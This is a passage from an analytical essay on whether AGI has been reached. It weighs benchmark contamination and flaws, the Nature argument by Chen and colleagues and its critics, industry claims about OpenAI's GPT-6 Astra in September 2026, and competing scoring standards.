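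If the current approach could not lead to general intelligence, one weakness would remain about as bad as ever while scores on everything else rose. Open-ended research is a plausible candidate. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answers, as it can in mathematics and many programming tasks, and nobody has a program that can reliably tell whether a research question is worth asking. If that is a serious limitation, models may keep improving at checkable tasks without becoming good researchers.

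Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their study with newer models and more papers. If scores rise from 1 or 2 to 4 or 5, that would be good evidence of a staircase. If they don't rise even after models have solved nearly every FrontierMath problem, that would be evidence of a tree. For now, the record is a good reason to expect further progress on problems with checkable answers, but a much weaker reason to expect AGI.

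### What flawed tests can and cannot show

All of this relies on tests that may not measure what they are supposed to. The most familiar problem is contamination, where a model's training data includes a test's questions or answers, so the model can score well by remembering them. Developers may also train a model on questions very similar to those in a test. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts a related objection made in 2019 by François Chollet, who created the original ARC test. He argued that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can increase with enough training data without making a system any better at reasoning in general.

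SWE-bench Verified tests how well models fix real faults in software. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the test, which found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, making their scores too high. OpenAI also examined 138 of the 500 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of these, or about 16 per cent of the whole test, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions and so made scores too low. In September Epoch AI rated the test "Flawed".

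As with the evidence from the brain's complexity, how much a flaw matters depends on how much more likely the result is under one hypothesis than the other. Suppose a model with the ability has a 90 per cent chance of a high score and a model without it has a 10 per cent chance. The ratio is 9, so a high score should raise someone's confidence that the model has the ability from 50 per cent to 90 per cent. If leaked answers raise the less able model's chance to 60 per cent, the ratio falls to 1.5, and the same score should raise confidence only to 60 per cent. The leak makes the evidence much weaker, but it doesn't show that the model can't do the task, since the model might have scored well without the answers.

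Models can rely less on memory when test material is unpublished. ARC Prize keeps some of its games private, and Kirgis and colleagues used unpublished research questions. But developers can still prepare a model for a type of game without knowing the specific games. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that some independent researchers and benchmark creators attribute Astra's record scores to heavy optimisation of its prompts. The 37-percentage-point gap between the two harnesses shows how much test conditions can matter.

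*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that rising scores can't show that a system meets the requirements of general intelligence, because existing benchmarks don't test all of them. This is a fair objection to calling a system AGI, even if the tests are perfectly clean. It is a less persuasive objection to the evidence of progress, because a test can provide evidence about one requirement without covering the others.

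### The case that AGI is already here

Some people thought the evidence was sufficient long before Astra. In the 2023 Noema essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued that the important step was generality, which language models had already achieved. They compared the models of the time with ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, which later machines far surpassed.

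The best-known version of the argument appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answer yes. The four of them work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science. Their argument is roughly this:

1. We conclude that other people are generally intelligent from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
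2. Current language models show abilities as broad and deep as those that convince us in people.
3. None of the differences between models and people gives us a good reason to judge the models by a higher standard.
4. So current language models are generally intelligent.

This is an inference to the best explanation. If a neighbour repairs your radio, explains a joke and beats you at chess, her intelligence explains all three better than a series of lucky accidents does.

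Johnson, who wrote about the article for the University of California, describes three tiers of evidence. The first is basic literacy and the ability to hold a conversation. In a Turing test in 2025, judges identified the language model GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. The second tier includes gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues think that models have reached the first two tiers and that it would be unfair to demand the third, because very few people reach it.

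The weakest step in the argument is inferring from a sample of abilities that a system has all the others. This inference is fairly safe for people. Someone who wins a gold medal in mathematics can almost certainly learn a colleague's name and remember it next week. Standard language models can win the medal without being able to learn and remember the name. Their abilities don't go together the way human abilities do, so the same evidence supports a weaker conclusion about them. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) makes a similar point by calling human-level intelligence a "grab bag of abilities". There may therefore be no single answer to whether a machine has it.

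### Bodies, goals and mistakes

Chen and colleagues reply to many objections, several of which Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes. They answer the objection that models have no bodies by saying that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. Will Conner, a reader, objects that Hawking had a body and acted on his own initiative. He thinks the real issue is whether a system can respond to feedback from its surroundings. That is a better objection, but ARC-AGI-3 tests this ability directly, and Astra learned the test's games by acting and seeing what happened.

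Daniel Story, another reader, noticed that Chen and colleagues start from the informal definition of AGI, which takes humans as its standard, but later call it anthropocentric to expect physical abilities. Leaving out physical tasks from the start avoids this inconsistency.

Conner's main complaint is about autonomy. It seems plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations and adapt its behaviour to pursue them. Chen and colleagues accept that current models don't form independent goals, but say that "intelligence does not require autonomy". They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as something that gives accurate answers only when asked. Conner thinks this merely asserts what they need to prove.

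AGI doesn't need the autonomy to choose its overall aims, but many cognitive tasks require the autonomy to set smaller goals and change them when they turn out to be mistaken. Similarly, nobody considers a new employee unintelligent for waiting to hear what her job is, but she has to set smaller goals for herself once she has it. The research agents had a little of this autonomy, since they chose their own experiments, but not enough to abandon a bad plan.

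Chen and colleagues' reply about false statements has a similar weakness. They point out that people also have false memories and confidently assert things that aren't true. Another reader answers that a philosophy professor asked about an unfamiliar topic can usually warn you where her answers may be wrong. An experiment described by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* supports this. When people judged the reliability of news sources on thin or mixed evidence, they often lowered their confidence or declined to decide. Language models often reached the same final ratings as people, but tended to be confident in those uncertain cases. This is a difference in ability as well as style, because most jobs require knowing when to check an answer.

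They also reply to the objection that models need far more data than children do. They say that a player who took ten years to become a chess master plays as well as one who took a single year. This argument works for chess, where only the final standard of play matters, but less well for AGI, which also requires the ability to learn new tasks.

### Maudlin's look-up table

The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejects the whole approach, arguing in the comments on Daily Nous that intelligence can't consist of behaviour. He says a look-up table like the one for conversation described earlier could give all the right replies without being intelligent. To the objection that the table would have to be larger than the visible universe, he answers that its size is irrelevant because his example concerns what the word "intelligence" means.

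He is right that good answers don't guarantee intelligence in the ordinary sense. But Chen and colleagues need only the claim that good answers are strong evidence of it, and the size of the table matters a great deal to the strength of that evidence. A machine that talks sensibly for an hour can't be reading its replies from a complete table, because the table would be too large. Maudlin adds that language models prove that an unintelligent system with mostly good answers needn't be so large, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

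His other argument is better. In a grocery shop, a quick look is enough to tell that something is a real apple, but it wouldn't be if you learned that many people had spent years making convincing imitations of fruit. Similarly, knowing that engineers built a machine to produce human-like text should make us more cautious about such text. Their aim gives us a second explanation for the machine's good conversation, which we don't have for a neighbour's.

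This seems to be a strong reason to give little weight to the Turing test, which rewards imitation. It applies much less to an unfamiliar game or an unsolved problem, because there is no human answer to imitate. ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath therefore provide better evidence than the 73 per cent result on the Turing test. None of this evidence would persuade Maudlin, who says that output alone could never be enough. He and Chen disagree partly about what a word means, as Searle and his opponents did, and the informal definition of AGI doesn't depend on which of them is right.

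### A known mechanism

*Nature* also published replies. In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) objects to treating people and language models as two black boxes and judging both by their outputs. He argues that intelligence is the only explanation we have for human behaviour, because nobody fully understands how the mind produces it. But engineers built language models and know that they work by statistical optimisation of the next token, which in his view explains what the models do without appealing to intelligence. He accepts that AGI may be possible, but thinks that establishing it would require behaviour that a system's known mechanism can't fully explain. In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, a longer essay in Italian, he adds that not understanding human thought doesn't entitle us to claim that we don't understand machines we made ourselves.

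Two explanations of the same behaviour can both be true. The arithmetic inside a chess program completely determines its moves, but the program also gave up its queen because this led to checkmate in three moves. Someone who knew only the arithmetic would miss that important reason. Similarly, "it predicts the next token" describes a language model's training and output, but it doesn't explain why the model solves one problem and fails at another. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, says of these systems that "we do not understand why we were successful".

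Under Vannacci's requirement, people would also no longer count as intelligent if neuroscientists one day fully worked out the brain's mechanism, because human behaviour would then have a sufficient explanation that didn't mention intelligence. Yet nobody would conclude that humans had stopped being intelligent. The requirement would also exclude every other physical system once we understood its mechanism.

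Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply to the same article with an argument that doesn't depend on knowing the mechanism. They say that very different processes can produce similar behaviour, and that the difference shows up when conditions change. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when they had never seen the photographs before, but nobody inferred that the pigeons could reason about people. On this view, AGI originally meant reliability in unfamiliar conditions, which success on familiar tests doesn't show.

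They are right about what to test for, but some of their evidence that models fail the test is already old. They cite a 2023 study that found AI could do few workplace tasks reliably, and they argue that correct proofs of open problems mostly recombined existing techniques. The later results from ARC-AGI-3 are closer to the test they ask for, because every game is new to the model, though the games are much simpler than real life.

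### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web (2026) points out that Huang had sold OpenAI the chips and was replying to the head of the company that built the data centre.

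Neither man specified a definition or a test, as the AGI Society noted in its report a week after the release. This is a bigger problem than their financial interest, which doesn't make their claims false. Both had been clearer earlier in the year, according to R&D World. Brockman had put progress toward AGI at "70 to 80%" and expected it to handle almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. Huang had already said that AGI existed, but he meant an agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He said there was no chance that 100,000 such agents could build a company like Nvidia.

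The AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over many decades. For both Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, its only evidence came from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain from the machine's design. That requirement is similar to Vannacci's and has the same drawback, since a machine could fail simply because its designers understood it well.

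The Society also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. OpenAI said that a stronger, unreleased model had produced the Navier–Stokes proof, while Astra had helped to check it, so the proof can't count towards the claim that Astra is AGI. If a company's separate models could each do some of what a person does, it wouldn't have built AGI unless it could combine them into one system.

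ARC Prize was more cautious than Brockman or Huang. It called Astra's results a major milestone but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games in its test have fixed rules and definite goals, which most situations in life lack. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher quoted by ACS, says the test measures only one part of AGI, the ability to adapt efficiently to new problems. He doubts there will ever be a single test for AGI, because AGI is by definition general.

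### Eight tasks out of ten, or a hundred points

Gary Marcus, who co-wrote the reply about pigeons, answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes Marcus's complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus preferred a list of ten very different tasks he had drawn up for a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. They had agreed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality.

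A list like this is harder to prepare for than a single test, and Marcus and Brundage fixed it in advance. But Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. These include writing a Pulitzer-worthy book, writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay and making a Nobel-worthy discovery. A system that managed the other seven tasks would still fall one short of passing, and so would almost every human. Failing is therefore weak evidence against AGI, though passing would be excellent evidence for it.

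Hendrycks and colleagues, including Marcus, chose a standard closer to an ordinary person's abilities. Its ten components come from a theory of human intelligence that psychologists developed from test results. Fortune (2026) calls this theory the best-supported model of human cognition. A system's total score is the sum of its ten component scores. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57, which looks like steady progress towards 100.

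A sum lets strength in one component make up for weakness in another. If general intelligence requires all ten to work together, it might be better to multiply them and take the tenth root:

$$G = (s_1 \times s_2 \times \dots \times s_{10})^{1/10}.$$

Ten components at 6 points each would give 6 out of 10. GPT-5 would get zero because it scored zero on long-term memory storage. The same test results make GPT-5 look more than halfway to AGI or nowhere near it, depending on how one combines them. Neither formula is obviously correct. A system can get a high sum while lacking an ability that may be essential, and a single zero makes the product zero however well the system does on the other nine components.

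### How the definition changes the verdict

Experts who know the same facts therefore disagree about whether AGI has been built. Musser interviewed three of them after Astra's release for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Agüera y Arcas still thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were general even though they weren't very good. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn much better from much less. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, says Astra only does faster what he could do himself. That can't disqualify Astra, because AGI only has to match people. His other complaint, that it lacks a creative spark, is more relevant, since people's cognitive tasks include inventing things.

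| Standard | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One system can do many tasks it wasn't directly trained for (Agüera y Arcas) | Met by 2023 | Range of requests that language models could handle |
| Breadth and depth comparable to an individual person's (Chen and colleagues) | Met by early 2026, in their view | Conversation, olympiads and PhD-level problems |
| Can acquire any human skill as efficiently as a person (ARC Prize) | Not established | Fewer moves than people, but only in simple games |
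| Full marks on all ten components (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not met by GPT-5 | 57 points out of 100, with none for long-term memory storage |
| Almost all cognitive tasks, including learning new ones (the definition used here) | Not established | Strong results on checkable problems, poor ones on open-ended research |

The last verdict depends mostly on learning. The games in ARC-AGI-3 show that Astra can learn something new quickly, but a game is short enough for the model to keep what it needs in its notes and stored reasoning. A job takes months to learn, and many of its skills are hard to write down. Brian Leiter reports that law professors have found language models decide cases more like students than like judges. He thinks this is because the models learn from written decisions, while judges also act on reasons they never write down. A new judge picks these up from colleagues and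 experience.

One test on the AGI Society's list, proposed by the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, would come closer to settling the question. It judges machines by whether they can do the jobs that people are paid to do. Developers could pass it by training a system separately for every job, so the examiners would have to choose the jobs after the system was finished, give it the training that a new employee gets, and check several months later whether it could still do the work.
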